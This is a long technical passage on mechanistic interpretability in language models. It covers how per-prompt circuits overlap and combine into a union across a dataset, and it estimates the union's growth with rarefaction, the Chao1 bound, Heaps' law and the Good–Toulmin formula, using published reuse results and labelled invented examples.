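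Edge Pruning also took only slightly longer on the larger dataset (51 minutes instead of 46), because the number of optimisation steps stayed the same. EAP's running time rose from 21 seconds to more than three hours.

In a second experiment, they used CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model for code, to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". They optimised one circuit for prompts that gave instructions and another for prompts that gave three solved examples. Out of 3.87 million edges, the instruction circuit had 1,041 and the solved-example circuit had 1,464, with 653 edges in both.

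| | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 82% | 89.25% |
| Circuit for instructions | 79.25% | 74.5% |
| Circuit for solved examples | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| The 653 shared edges | 72.5% | 68.25% |

Guessing would get about half of these right, so the shared edges alone can do a substantial part of the task, unlike component A in the invented example. The union of the two circuits would have 1,041 + 1,464 − 653 = 1,852 edges, about a quarter more than the larger circuit. The union therefore stays small for these two kinds of prompt, but each circuit already combines thousands of expressions, so we can't tell how much the circuits for single expressions differ.

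That limits what we can learn from Edge Pruning about the gap between a prompt and a dataset. It returns one set of edges and no record of which prompts use which. It can also fit rare prompts poorly, because its loss is still an average. In the invented example, the set with the lowest squared loss included D because prompt 5 was one of five. With 99 prompts like the first and only one like the fifth, the best set of three would again be A, B and C. Bhaskar and colleagues also warn, more generally, that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent how the full model computes its answer.

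### How much of a circuit recurs from prompt to prompt

The most thorough measurement of usage frequencies so far comes from Li and Subramani. They used five models: the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects in a short passage (CopyColors), and easier and harder school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). They traced 1,000 prompts per task with both EAP-IG and RelP. The results below are for circuits containing the top 10% of components.

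They take the consensus set as the task's circuit and measure how much of an average per-prompt circuit it covers:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

In the invented example, the consensus set A and B covers all of the first three circuits and half of the other two, so Reuse@50% is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 80%.

The medians given earlier, 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks and 3.9% for neurons, are for P = 50% under EAP-IG. Under RelP, they were 78.4% and 4.5%. Requiring more agreement lowered reuse for both kinds of component. For heads and blocks under EAP-IG, mean reuse was 60.8% at P = 85% and 38.5% at P = 100%, so even the strict core made up over a third of an average circuit. For neurons, reuse was below 2% at P = 75% and near zero at 85%, so these tasks have almost no neuron-level core.

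Even 3.9% is more than chance would produce. If the circuits were random, each neuron would appear in about 100 of the 1,000, and almost none would appear in 500. Many prompts of a task therefore share a small set of neurons.

The high figure for heads and blocks is less impressive than it looks, because a whole MLP block does so many things that it ranks near the top on nearly every prompt, leaving the circuits little room to differ. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so its top 10% is 24 components. On addition, all 24 components in the consensus set are MLP blocks. The model's consensus sets for IOI and true-or-false logic are identical, although the tasks have little in common.

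Taking the top 10% of neurons gives a very large circuit of about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, many of which were probably included almost arbitrarily. Li and Subramani's results for smaller circuits show that this explains some, but not all, of the low reuse. In Gemma 2 2B, the consensus set for addition has 851 neurons (3.6%) when each circuit has about 24,000, and 348 (15%) when each has about 2,400. On ARC Challenge, the consensus set has only 37 neurons (1.5%) at the smaller size, so even the highest-scoring neurons mostly differ from one science question to the next.

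### Do the shared components matter, and only for this task?

A component could recur simply because it scores highly on any text. Li and Subramani therefore ablated each consensus set, by setting its activations to zero, and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Removing any large part of a model does some harm, so they also ablated a random set from outside the consensus set, with the same number of components and the same mix of heads and blocks. They call the difference necessity:

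$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the consensus set}}{\text{accuracy of the whole model}}$$

Suppose a model normally gets 90% right, but 72% without the random set and 27% without the consensus set. The necessity is then (72 − 27) / 90 = 0.5.

They then compared tasks using the specificity gap, which is the drop in a task's accuracy when they ablate its own consensus set, minus the average drop when they ablate the other five tasks' sets.

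| Components and scoring method | Median reuse, P = 50% | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

With heads and blocks under EAP-IG, the gap is practically zero. Ablating the consensus set for IOI, for example, harms performance on another task about as much as ablating that task's own set. This fits with the overlap in Llama 3.2 3B, where all six sets share 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. High reuse at this level therefore mostly shows that the model relies on the same general components across tasks, and is weak evidence that a task has one mechanism of its own.

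Neurons show the opposite pattern. Their consensus set is a small part of each circuit, yet ablating it lowers the model's accuracy far more than ablating a random set does, and mostly on the task the consensus set came from. These results hold when Li and Subramani replace activations with averages instead of zeros.

The necessity scores for neurons are more trustworthy than those for heads and blocks, because enough neurons remain outside the consensus set to draw a random set for comparison. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition consensus set includes all 28 MLP blocks, so no random set from outside it can have the same mix of heads and blocks. Removing a control set with fewer blocks probably does less harm, which would make the heads and blocks in the consensus set look more necessary than they are.

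IOI is an exception, because ablating its neuron consensus set leaves accuracy unchanged. The neurons that most IOI prompts share are therefore not the ones that pick the name. In a follow-up on Gemma 2 2B with SAE features as components, ablating the 256 features in the consensus set also left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own circuit made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. The per-prompt circuits are several times larger than the consensus set, but size alone seems unlikely to explain such a difference. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. If so, the consensus set omits the components that a researcher studying IOI wants to find, and only the union would include them.

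### Features, scoring methods and training

Researchers train autoencoders to find meaningful units, so features might recur more often than neurons. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 features per layer. Mean feature reuse at P = 50% was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and 91% to 100% for heads and blocks, depending on the task. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Reuse stayed between 2% and 5% on true-or-false logic and the two science sets. Autoencoders with four times as many features didn't raise reuse on any of the three tasks Li and Subramani checked.

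The feature consensus sets were about as specific as the neuron sets and about ten times smaller, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Features therefore give a shorter list to study when measuring a union, but they may not solve the problem of variation between prompts. This result comes from one model, and its autoencoders left 6% to 53% of the variance in activations unexplained, depending on the layer. That unexplained variance could include recurring components.

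The circuit also depends heavily on the scoring method. EAP-IG and RelP ranked the components of the same prompt quite differently, with a mean rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would be perfect agreement). Li and Subramani measure the overlap between two consensus sets as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP sets overlapped by 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons. The EAP-IG sets of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 for heads and blocks, so at this level changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The contrast between blocks and neurons appears under both methods, so it is fairly secure, but a list of particular components from either method is not. Circuits from different methods should not be combined in one union, because it would grow merely because the methods disagree.

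Reuse also falls during training. Li and Subramani traced heads and blocks at ten points in the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, using 500 prompts per task. At P = 95%, reuse was between 44% and 67% within the first 32 billion tokens. Most of the fall came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. Reuse then ranged from 0% to 26% until the main training stage ended at about 4 trillion tokens.

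For most of the time that reuse was falling, the model could barely do addition, the colour questions or the science questions. High reuse early on may just mean that an untrained model responds to every prompt in much the same way, so the fall need not mean that a general procedure broke up into special cases. In a final stage of training on selected data, accuracy on the colour questions rose from 38% to 98% and reuse on them rose to between 30% and 33%, while reuse on IOI fell to 7%. So reuse doesn't simply fall as a model improves, and a change in reuse is hard to interpret without knowing how well the model does the task.

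### What the published figures imply for the union

Li and Subramani don't report the size of any union, so the lower limit below is our own calculation from their published medians.

Every circuit has the same size, $k$, so $n$ circuits have $nk$ places to fill. When all circuits are equally large, reuse is simply the share of these places that the consensus set fills. Call it $R$. A consensus component can fill at most $n$ places, one per prompt, so there must be at least $Rk$ of them. Every other component fills fewer than $Pn$ places, so filling the remaining $(1-R)nk$ takes at least $(1-R)k/P$ more. Together:

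$$|U| \;\ge\; k\left(R + \frac{1-R}{P}\right)$$

In the invented example, $k = 2$, $R = 0.8$ and $P = 0.5$, which gives 2.4, so the union must have at least three components, and it has four.

For neurons under EAP-IG, $k$ is 10% of the model and $R$ is 0.039, so the union is at least 10% × (0.039 + 0.961 / 0.5), or about 19.6% of all neurons. For heads and MLP blocks, with $R = 0.886$, it is at least about 11.1%. The lower bound rises as reuse falls, so both bounds hold for at least half of the combinations of model and task.

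The published figure for neuron reuse in Gemma 2 2B needs checking. The reported mean is 9.4%, which is also the ratio of the average consensus set (2,242 neurons) to each circuit (23,962 neurons). By Li and Subramani's formula, reuse should be lower than this ratio unless every consensus neuron appears in every circuit, and hardly any do. They may have reported the ratio instead of reuse, in which case true median reuse for neurons would be between 2% and 3.9%. The lower limits hold either way, because lower reuse would mean that the consensus set fills even fewer places and leaves more for other neurons.

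These limits are very cautious. They assume that every component outside the consensus set appears on just under half of the prompts, which keeps the number of different components as small as possible. At P = 50%, the formula can't give more than 20% even if reuse is zero. If the remaining components appear less often, it takes more of them to fill the same places:

| Components outside the consensus set appear on | Union of heads and MLP blocks | Union of neurons |
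|---|---|---|
| just under 50% of prompts (the lower limit) | 11.1% | 19.6% |
| 20% of prompts | 14.6% | 48.4% |
| 10% of prompts | 20.3% | 96.5% |

The published medians don't rule out the last row, or a union that includes the whole model. Part of any such union would be included only because of scoring errors or the fixed 10% quota. Combining the 1,000 circuits for each task would show how large the traced unions are and would require little extra work.

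The gap between one prompt's circuit and the whole dataset's therefore depends on which components are counted. At the median, one prompt's circuit could contain up to 90% of the heads and blocks that the whole dataset uses, but at most about 51% of the neurons.

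## Measuring how the union grows with more prompts

The growth curve plots the size of the union against the number of prompts traced. We need it to judge whether another prompt would add anything to the union of 1,000 circuits, because we can't tell from the union's final size alone. Plotting the curve takes little extra work once the circuits exist. It is harder to choose the prompts and to avoid reading too much into how the curve bends.

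### From a list of circuits to a curve

The researcher first has to define the population of prompts that the curve describes, specifying which templates, names and objects can occur, how often each occurs, and whether to include prompts that the model gets wrong. "IOI sentences" is too vague. The researcher then draws prompts at random from this population, traces each one with the same method and stopping rule, and adds the circuits to the union one at a time.

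The shape of the curve depends on the order in which prompts are added. In the five-prompt example from the previous section, three circuits contain A and B, one contains A and C, and one contains A and D. Adding them in that order gives unions of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 components, so the union seems to have only just started growing. The reverse order gives 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4, so the union seems to have saturated. Researchers usually deal with this by averaging the union's size over many random orders, which gives 2, 2.7, 3.2, 3.6 and 4 in this example.

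There is an exact formula for this average, so shuffling is optional. If component $c$ appears in $k_c$ of the $N$ circuits, the average union of $n$ of them is

$$\bar U(n) = \sum_c \left[\,1 - \binom{N-k_c}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that none of $n$ randomly selected circuits contains $c$. Ecologists call this calculation rarefaction and use it to compare how many species different surveys found.

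The scatter between curves from different random prompt orders makes a poor error bar. Every order ends at the same union, so the scatter shrinks to zero at the last prompt, even if there are only five prompts. Comparing the curves from two independent sets of prompts gives a much better idea of the uncertainty.

It helps to plot the curve on both linear and logarithmic axes. On linear axes, the slope is the number of components each additional prompt adds. On logarithmic axes, the slope shows the factor by which the union grows when the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the curve is a straight line if that factor is constant.

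### The growth formula

Suppose the model uses component $c$ on a share $p_c$ of all prompts in the population. A random prompt leaves $c$ out with probability $1 - p_c$, and $n$ independent prompts all leave it out with probability $(1-p_c)^n$. The expected size of the union is therefore

$$E|U_n| = \sum_c \left[1 - (1-p_c)^n\right]$$

With $n = 1$, this is $\sum_c p_c$, so the mean size of a per-prompt circuit is the sum of the usage frequencies. Many different sets of frequencies have the same sum, so the mean size doesn't determine how large the union will become.

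The formula allows components to occur together in any pattern, but it assumes that the prompts are independent draws and that the $p_c$ are the true frequencies, which are unknown. Using observed frequencies instead doesn't work. A component that appears in one of 100 circuits has an observed frequency of 1%, and the formula would then give it only a 63% chance of being in the union of those same 100 circuits. Components that haven't appeared yet would get a frequency of zero.

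The expected number of components that the next prompt adds is

$$E|U_{n+1}| - E|U_n| = \sum_c p_c (1-p_c)^n$$

No term in this sum can rise as $n$ grows, so the expected curve never bends upwards. Almost any growth curve will therefore seem to flatten on linear axes, so the bend alone is not evidence that the union is close to its final size.

### Fifty components per prompt, and two very different unions

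Two invented tasks have the same mean circuit size but very different numbers of relevant components. In the "pool task", the model has 100 relevant components and uses each on half of the prompts. In the "tail task", it uses 20 components on every prompt and each of another 30,000 on one prompt in a thousand. The average circuit has 100 × 0.5 = 50 components in the pool task and 20 + 30,000 × 0.001 = 50 in the tail task.

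| Prompts traced | Union in the pool task | Union in the tail task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 319 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,876 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 18,989 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 30,019 |

Ten prompts are enough to find nearly every component of the pool task, but in the tail task, more than a third of the components are still missing after a thousand prompts.

Comparing circuits two at a time would hardly reveal the difference, because pairwise overlap determines only the second point on the growth curve, the size of the union for two prompts. Two circuits from the pool task share about 25 of the 75 components that appear in either, an overlap of 0.33. Two from the tail task share about 20 of 80, an overlap of 0.25.

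This matters for *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which proposes to edit a model's knowledge by changing the circuit behind each fact. The paper compares all 19,900 pairs among 200 circuits in GPT-2 Large and finds much more overlap than between random sets of the same sizes. It concludes that the circuits share strong common structure, and suggests storing representative circuits as a starting point for later edits and refining them for each fact where needed. The evidence for a shared part seems good, but high overlap doesn't ensure that stored circuits would cover most of a new one. In the tail task, circuits overlap about 300 times as much as random sets, yet circuits stored from 100 prompts would still lack more than half of what the next prompt uses.

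### What the components seen only once can tell us

Ecologists have the same problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. Their methods, which rely on the species found least often, apply directly, with prompts in place of traps and components in place of species. Let $f_1$ be the number of components that appear in exactly one of the $n$ circuits, and $f_2$ the number that appear in exactly two.

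The next prompt should add about $f_1/n$ new components. If the circuits are put in random order, the last one adds only the components that appear in no other circuit. Each of the $f_1$ components seen once has a 1 in $n$ chance of being in the last circuit, so the last prompt adds $f_1/n$ on average, and the next one should add slightly fewer. In the five-prompt example, C and D each appear once, so the last step of the averaged curve is 2/5 = 0.4.

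In the tail task, we'd expect about 2,717 components to appear exactly once among 100 prompts, so we estimate that the next prompt will add about 27 new components, more than half of an average circuit. After 1,000 prompts, the estimate is still about 11. In the pool task, the estimate is practically zero after 100 prompts.

Dividing the same count, $f_1$, by the size of the union gives roughly the slope on logarithmic axes. If 94% of the components found so far have appeared only once, as in the tail task after 100 prompts, doubling the number of prompts will nearly double the union.

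Estimating the final total is harder, because some components may be too rare to have left any trace. The ecologist and statistician Anne Chao published a lower bound in 1984 that uses only $f_1$ and $f_2$. *Deriving the Chao1 estimator for species richness* derives it for counts of individual animals, and the derivation for prompts is nearly the same. Let $f_0$ be the number of components the model uses somewhere in the population but not on any prompt traced so far. The expected counts are

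$$E[f_0] = \sum_c (1-p_c)^n, \quad E[f_1] = \sum_c n\,p_c(1-p_c)^{n-1}, \quad E[f_2] = \sum_c \tfrac{n(n-1)}{2}\,p_c^2(1-p_c)^{n-2}$$

where the sums run over components with $p_c > 0$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sums of the squares, links the three:

$$\Big(\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^{n-1}\Big)^2 \le \sum_c (1-p_c)^n \; \sum_c p_c^2(1-p_c)^{n-2}$$

Putting the expected counts into this, and then replacing them with the counts actually observed, gives the estimate

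$$\hat U_{\text{total}} = |U_n| + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

In the tail task after 100 prompts, $f_1$ is about 2,717 and $f_2$ about 135, so the bound is roughly 2,876 + 27,144 = 30,020. This matches the true total, even though the sample contains less than a tenth of the components. The bound is this accurate because all the rare components have the same frequency, the only case where the two sides of the inequality are equal. When frequencies vary, the true total is higher than the bound, sometimes by a lot. *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model* describes accurate estimation as still a challenge, especially where species differ greatly in how common they are.

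Tracing errors can also produce components that appear only once. They inflate both estimates, and Chao's more than the other because it squares $f_1$.

### Heaps' law

In many collections, new items keep turning up, but ever more slowly. The standard example is a text, in which the number of different words grows roughly as a power of the text's length. This is Heaps' law. For a union of circuits it would read

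$$|U_n| \approx K n^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a hundred times as many prompts would give a union ten times as large. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line with slope $\beta$.

Such a curve arises when usage frequencies themselves follow a power law. Suppose the number of components with a frequency above $p$ is $Cp^{-\beta}$. After $n$ prompts, the union contains most of the components that the model uses more often than once in $n$ prompts, and few of the rarer ones. There are $Cn^{\beta}$ components above that line, so the union should grow as $n^\beta$. The full calculation only adds a constant factor:

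$$E|U_n| \approx C\,\Gamma(1-\beta)\,n^{\beta}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which gives a factor of about 1.77 for $\beta = 0.5$.

We can build a task of this kind that again has about 50 components per prompt. We rank the components from most to least used. The model uses the first 25 on every prompt and uses the component at each later rank $r$ on a fraction $(25/r)^2$ of prompts. The component at rank 50 then appears on a quarter of the prompts, and the one at rank 250 on one in a hundred. The expected union is about 443 components after 100 prompts, 1,401 after 1,000 and 4,431 after 10,000. At 1,000 prompts, the union is far larger than in the pool task and far smaller than in the tail task.

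Other frequency distributions give different curves. If each component is half as common as the one before it in the ranking, doubling the number of prompts adds only about one component. The tail task doesn't follow Heaps' law either, because its rare components all have the same frequency. On logarithmic axes, its curve has an average slope of 0.96 between 10 and 100 prompts, 0.82 between 100 and 1,000, and 0.20 between 1,000 and 10,000.

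It isn't clear which of these a real circuit union would resemble. *LLM in a flash* (Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2023) reports a power law for how often neurons are active together on ordinary web text. This makes very uneven usage plausible, but the result is about active neurons, not circuits.

### Why long forecasts fail

A straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence for a power law when it spans only a factor of ten. For example, a researcher who traced 100 prompts of the tail task might see an almost straight line. Extending it to 10,000 prompts would predict a union of about 234,000 components, nearly eight times as many as the task uses.

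A more careful method, the Good–Toulmin formula, makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. It predicts the number of new components in $tn$ further prompts from the numbers seen once, twice, three times and so on:

$$f_1 t - f_2 t^2 + f_3 t^3 - f_4 t^4 + \dots$$

For a doubling of the sample ($t = 1$), this works very well. With the expected counts for the tail task at 100 prompts, it predicts 2,587 new components in the next 100, and the true expected number is 2,584. For 900 more prompts, $t$ is 9, and a single component that appears in exactly four circuits lowers the forecast by $9^4 = 6{,}561$. The true expected growth is about 16,000, so chance variation in one component could change the forecast by a large fraction of the true growth. Smoothed versions shrink the later terms, which extends the range somewhat, but the range is still limited.

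A more serious problem is that very different tasks can look the same when the number of prompts is small. The table compares the tail task with a "longer-tail task", in which the model also uses 20 components on every prompt. It uses each of another 15,000 components on one prompt in a thousand, and each of another 150,000 on one prompt in ten thousand. The average circuit for this task again has 50 components.

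| Prompts traced | Union in the tail task | Union in the longer-tail task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 319 | 319 |
| 100 | 2,876 | 2,941 |
| 1,000 | 18,989 | 23,780 |
| 10,000 | 30,019 | 109,840 |
| No limit | 30,020 | 165,020 |

At 100 prompts, the unions differ by about 2%, which chance could easily produce. Chao's lower bound for the longer-tail task at that point is about 56,600, only about a third of the true total. A forecast of the union at two or even three times the number of prompts traced may be reasonable, but a forecast at a hundred times that number is mostly a guess about unseen components.

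Every growth curve must eventually flatten because a model has a finite number of components, but this may take too many prompts to matter in practice. If the model in the power-law task above had 300,000 neurons, the task would use its rarest neuron about once in 144 million prompts, and the curve would look like a power law in any experiment researchers could realistically run.

The curve can also flatten too soon because few neurons are left to add. If every circuit contains the top 10% of neurons, as in the main results of Li and Subramani, even circuits chosen at random would together include 90% of the model's neurons after 22 prompts and 99% after 44. A growth curve should therefore show the total number of components that could be counted, and flattening near that total is not evidence that the task has a limited set of mechanisms.

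### One template, many templates, many tasks

The same model can produce completely different curves for what sounds like the same task. Suppose that the tail task has 1,000 equally common templates, and that the model uses the 20 common components on all of them plus 30 that belong to the template at hand. Each of those 30,000 template components then has a frequency of one in a thousand, exactly as before. A researcher who can afford 1,000 traces might choose the prompts in several ways:

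| How the 1,000 prompts are chosen | Size of the union |
|---|---|
| All from one template | 50 |
| 100 from each of ten templates | 320 |
| At random from the whole population | 18,989 on average |
| One from each template | 30,020 |

All four numbers are correct, but they describe different populations or ways of sampling. The first would support a claim about only one template.

The estimators from ecology can be badly wrong here, because 100 prompts from the same template aren't independent draws from the task. In the second row, every component appears in at least 100 circuits. No component is seen only once, so the estimated number of new components from the next prompt is zero. Yet a prompt from an eleventh template would add 30. Counting templates instead of prompts fixes this, because 300 components appear in only one of the ten templates, which gives the correct estimate of 300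 / 10 = 30. If the prompts come in groups, the horizontal axis of the growth curve should also show the number of groups.

Real models partly resemble this example. Wu and colleagues found differences between templates in subject-verb agreement, IOI, and a task in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. Within one template, circuits were highly similar in most cases. This suggests that a curve for one template would flatten early and that a new template would often restart the growth. But the example exaggerates the differences between templates, since some real templates share most of their circuits.

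How the union grows also depends on the unit being counted. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* tested the IOI circuit on altered prompts, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) summarises the result as reuse of the circuit with additional input edges. In such a case, the number of attention heads in the union could stay flat while the number of edges rises.

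Within a task, the words in the prompts can vary as well as the templates. A dataset of common names might give a smaller union than one that also includes rare names. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes as largely unexamined the effect of changing the inputs while keeping the task and tracing method the same, and proposes word frequency as a natural place to start. Anyone who publishes a growth curve should therefore describe the words as carefully as the templates.

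Adding new tasks changes what the curve measures, and the union should then grow somewhat even if the model has a single procedure for each task. How much it grows again depends on the unit. Tasks that share most of their heads and MLP blocks may share few neurons, since Li and Subramani found neuron overlap only between closely related tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) measured the overlap between IOI and questions about the colours of objects as the proportion of shared nodes. It warns that such a number is hard to determine precisely because there is no settled rule for which components belong to a circuit. In a preliminary check on GPT-2 Large and XL, the overlap between the two tasks was also less obvious.

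### What researchers have measured so far

There appears to be no published growth curve for the circuits of a language model, but the data for one exist in the circuits of both Li and Subramani and Franco and colleagues. To group their IOI circuits, Franco and colleagues write each one as a list of ones and zeros, with an entry for every edge that appears in the dataset. The length of that list is the size of the union, so measuring it for random subsets of the prompts of different sizes would give the curve.

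A related, older experiment tested how many examples it takes to find a circuit. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, built 250 positive and 250 negative examples for each of three tasks: IOI, the year task, and completing the documentation of a Python function. The negative examples were similar texts without a correct answer. They trained a small autoencoder on the outputs of GPT-2 Small's attention heads and picked out the heads whose autoencoder codes differed between positive and negative examples. Training on ten examples gave the best results, and the method recovered the heads in the known circuits about as well as slower methods, or better.

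This doesn't mean ten prompts are enough to find a union. O'Neill and Bui scored their method by how well it recovered circuits that other researchers had already found by hand, such as the 26 heads for IOI. A head that matters on one sentence in a thousand wouldn't be on that list, so missing it wouldn't lower the score.

Engineers trying to make models run faster have measured a different kind of union. In some models, most neurons have an activation of exactly zero on any given token, so the computer can skip them. *Deja Vu* (2023) called this contextual sparsity, because the set of neurons needed depends on the text. It trained small predictors to guess the set, and cut the time to generate text by more than half compared with a leading system. But a computer that processes several tokens or texts together must load the union of their active neurons, meaning every neuron that is active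 for at least one of them.

*ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) plots how this union grows over the tokens of a text. In OPT-6.7B, a Meta model, only about 3% of neurons are active on an average token. If each token activated a random 3%, about 1% of the neurons would remain unused after 150 tokens ($0.97^{150}$), but about half were still unused. The random baseline is the growth formula with the same frequency for every neuron in a layer, and equal frequencies give the largest expected union for a given number of neurons and a given average frequency. Part of the gap may therefore arise because some neurons activate much more often than others. Neighbouring tokens also tend to share a topic, so 150 tokens of one text are far less varied than 150 separate prompts.

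Alizadeh and colleagues used the same effect to run models that don't fit in a computer's working memory. They kept the neurons that recent tokens used and loaded only the new ones. For OPT-6.7B, this lowered the data loaded per token from 0.9 to 0.2 gigabytes. They also plotted cumulative neuron use in Falcon 7B, after retraining it to have many zero activations, and the slope fell as more tokens came in. As with circuits, we'd expect a falling slope from almost any such average, so it doesn't show that the union was close to its limit.

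*Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest parallel to a growth curve over prompts, because it measures the union of active neurons across a batch of separate texts. In OPT-66B, this union grew with batch size until most of the saving from skipping inactive neurons was gone. In the early layers, fewer than 1% of neurons were active per token and the union stayed small even for large batches, while in deeper layers it grew much larger. A single growth curve for circuits may likewise hide large differences between layers, so it would be worth plotting one for each layer.

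Shrestha and colleagues also describe the sparsity of attention heads as independent of batch size, but this result gives no reason to think that the union of heads over many prompts stays small. They let each text use its own selection of heads, and these selections can be entirely different. The computer handles attention separately for each text, so it never has to load a union of heads.

None of these curves can stand in for a circuit curve, because an active neuron may have no effect on the predicted word. A neuron that is silent on the original prompt but active on the corrupted one can also belong to the circuit, because the difference between the two activations may matter. In models with smoother activation functions, counting active neurons is useless. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 0% of the relevant activations in the original Llama 7B were zero, so a single token already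 activates every neuron.

One of their experiments does test whether newly active neurons are needed. After 128 tokens, they alternated between stretches in which OPT-6.7B could load new neurons and stretches in which it could use only those already loaded. Its predictions became only slightly worse, whereas using a random selection of neurons made them noticeably worse. The restriction presumably excluded some neurons that would otherwise have been active, so the union of active neurons can keep growing after it already contains most of the neurons that matter for the text.

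## Separating new mechanisms from measurement error

OPT-6.7B did not need many of its newly active neurons, but those neurons did activate. A union of traced circuits can include components that matter on none of its prompts, because the tracing method overestimated their importance. It can also include components that matter but only duplicate the work of others already in the union. In both cases, the growth curve rises even though the model is using no new mechanism.

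### One wrong inclusion is enough

A component enters the union as soon as one circuit contains it, and no later circuit can take it out again. Even a small error rate can therefore produce a huge union. Of the models that Li and Subramani compared, the one with the most neurons has 350,208. Suppose a tracing method wrongly includes each of them on 0.1% of prompts, independently each time. That is about 350 wrong neurons per prompt, which is easy to overlook. In a circuit of 3,500 neurons (the top 1%), nine out of ten would still be right. But by the growth formula, the number of neurons wrongly included at least once in 1,000 prompts is

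$$350{,}208 \times (1 - 0.999^{1000}) \approx 221{,}000$$

or 63% of all the neurons in the model. If the other 3,150 neurons in each circuit were correct and the same on every prompt, the true union would never grow at all, and almost 99% of the measured union would be mistakes. The next prompt would still add about 129 new neurons.

Omissions do much less harm. If the model uses a neuron on 20 prompts and the method overlooks it half the time, the chance of missing it on all 20 is about one in a million.

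The calculation assumes the mistakes are independent across prompts. A method that made the same 350 mistakes on every prompt would add only 350 wrong neurons to the union, and all of them would look like part of the core. Real errors presumably repeat on some prompts but not all, so we can't work out the false growth from the error rate alone.

Fixing the size of every circuit creates a similar problem. If each circuit were a random 10% of the model's components, the circuits would together include 65% of the components after 10 prompts ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) and 99% after 44. We'd see this growth if the scores contained no information, so a measured curve should stay well below it. The comparison is only useful over the first few dozen prompts, because after that the random baseline includes nearly everything.

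### Other ways to get false growth

Some of the variation in attribution scores between prompts is approximation error. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) first computed exact scores for GPT-2 Small by intervening on every edge for each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was typically about half its mean. Exact scores have no approximation error, so this variation shows that some edges do matter more on some prompts. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The extra variation comes from the approximation, but it would still appear as growth in a union of circuits across prompts.

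Méloux and colleagues then used EAP-IG to search for task circuits on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawn with replacement from the same prompts. The average overlap between pairs of these circuits was 0.56 (edges in both, divided by edges in either). The overlap was 0.79 with freshly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. It would be surprising if rewording prompts really changed the circuit less than resampling the same prompts did. However, the team did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement sentences, so the averages don't cover the same tasks. All these circuits come from scores averaged over a dataset, so circuits for single prompts are probably even less stable.

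Better scoring can remove some of this noise. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which avoids EAP-IG's weighting problem by multiplying each slope along the path by the change in activation at that step:

$$a_e = \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} (e_{k+1} - e_k)\cdot \nabla_e L(z_k)$$

Here $z_k$ is the $k$-th blend of the corrupted and the original prompt, and $e_k$ is the edge's value on it. Circuits from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts each overlapped more than EAP-IG circuits or about as much, and were about equally faithful. So at least part of the disagreement between EAP-IG circuits was scoring error.

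Interchangeable components are a second source of false growth. In one comparison, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG with two different settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using the task of completing a range of years. The resulting circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared only three. Each circuit's answer differed from the model's on about one prompt in five, so neither was clearly better.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this directly on questions that take two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. He chose 12 neurons per question and overwrote them with their activations from the first-step question alone, which often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". He then did the same with all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Across three small models, overwriting all 12 changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In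 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened mostly when the model was unsure of its answer. The study was small, and he identified these alternatives from the logits without checking what the model went on to write.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a similar result from circuits for 16 story prompts. For some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the model's prediction, but removing that circuit left much of the predicted word's probability intact, so the model must have had another way to predict that word.

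If either of two neurons is enough to produce a behavior, tiny differences in score may determine which one is included in a prompt's circuit. The union of circuits over many prompts will contain both. Neither neuron is a mistake, but the second adds nothing new to the explanation.

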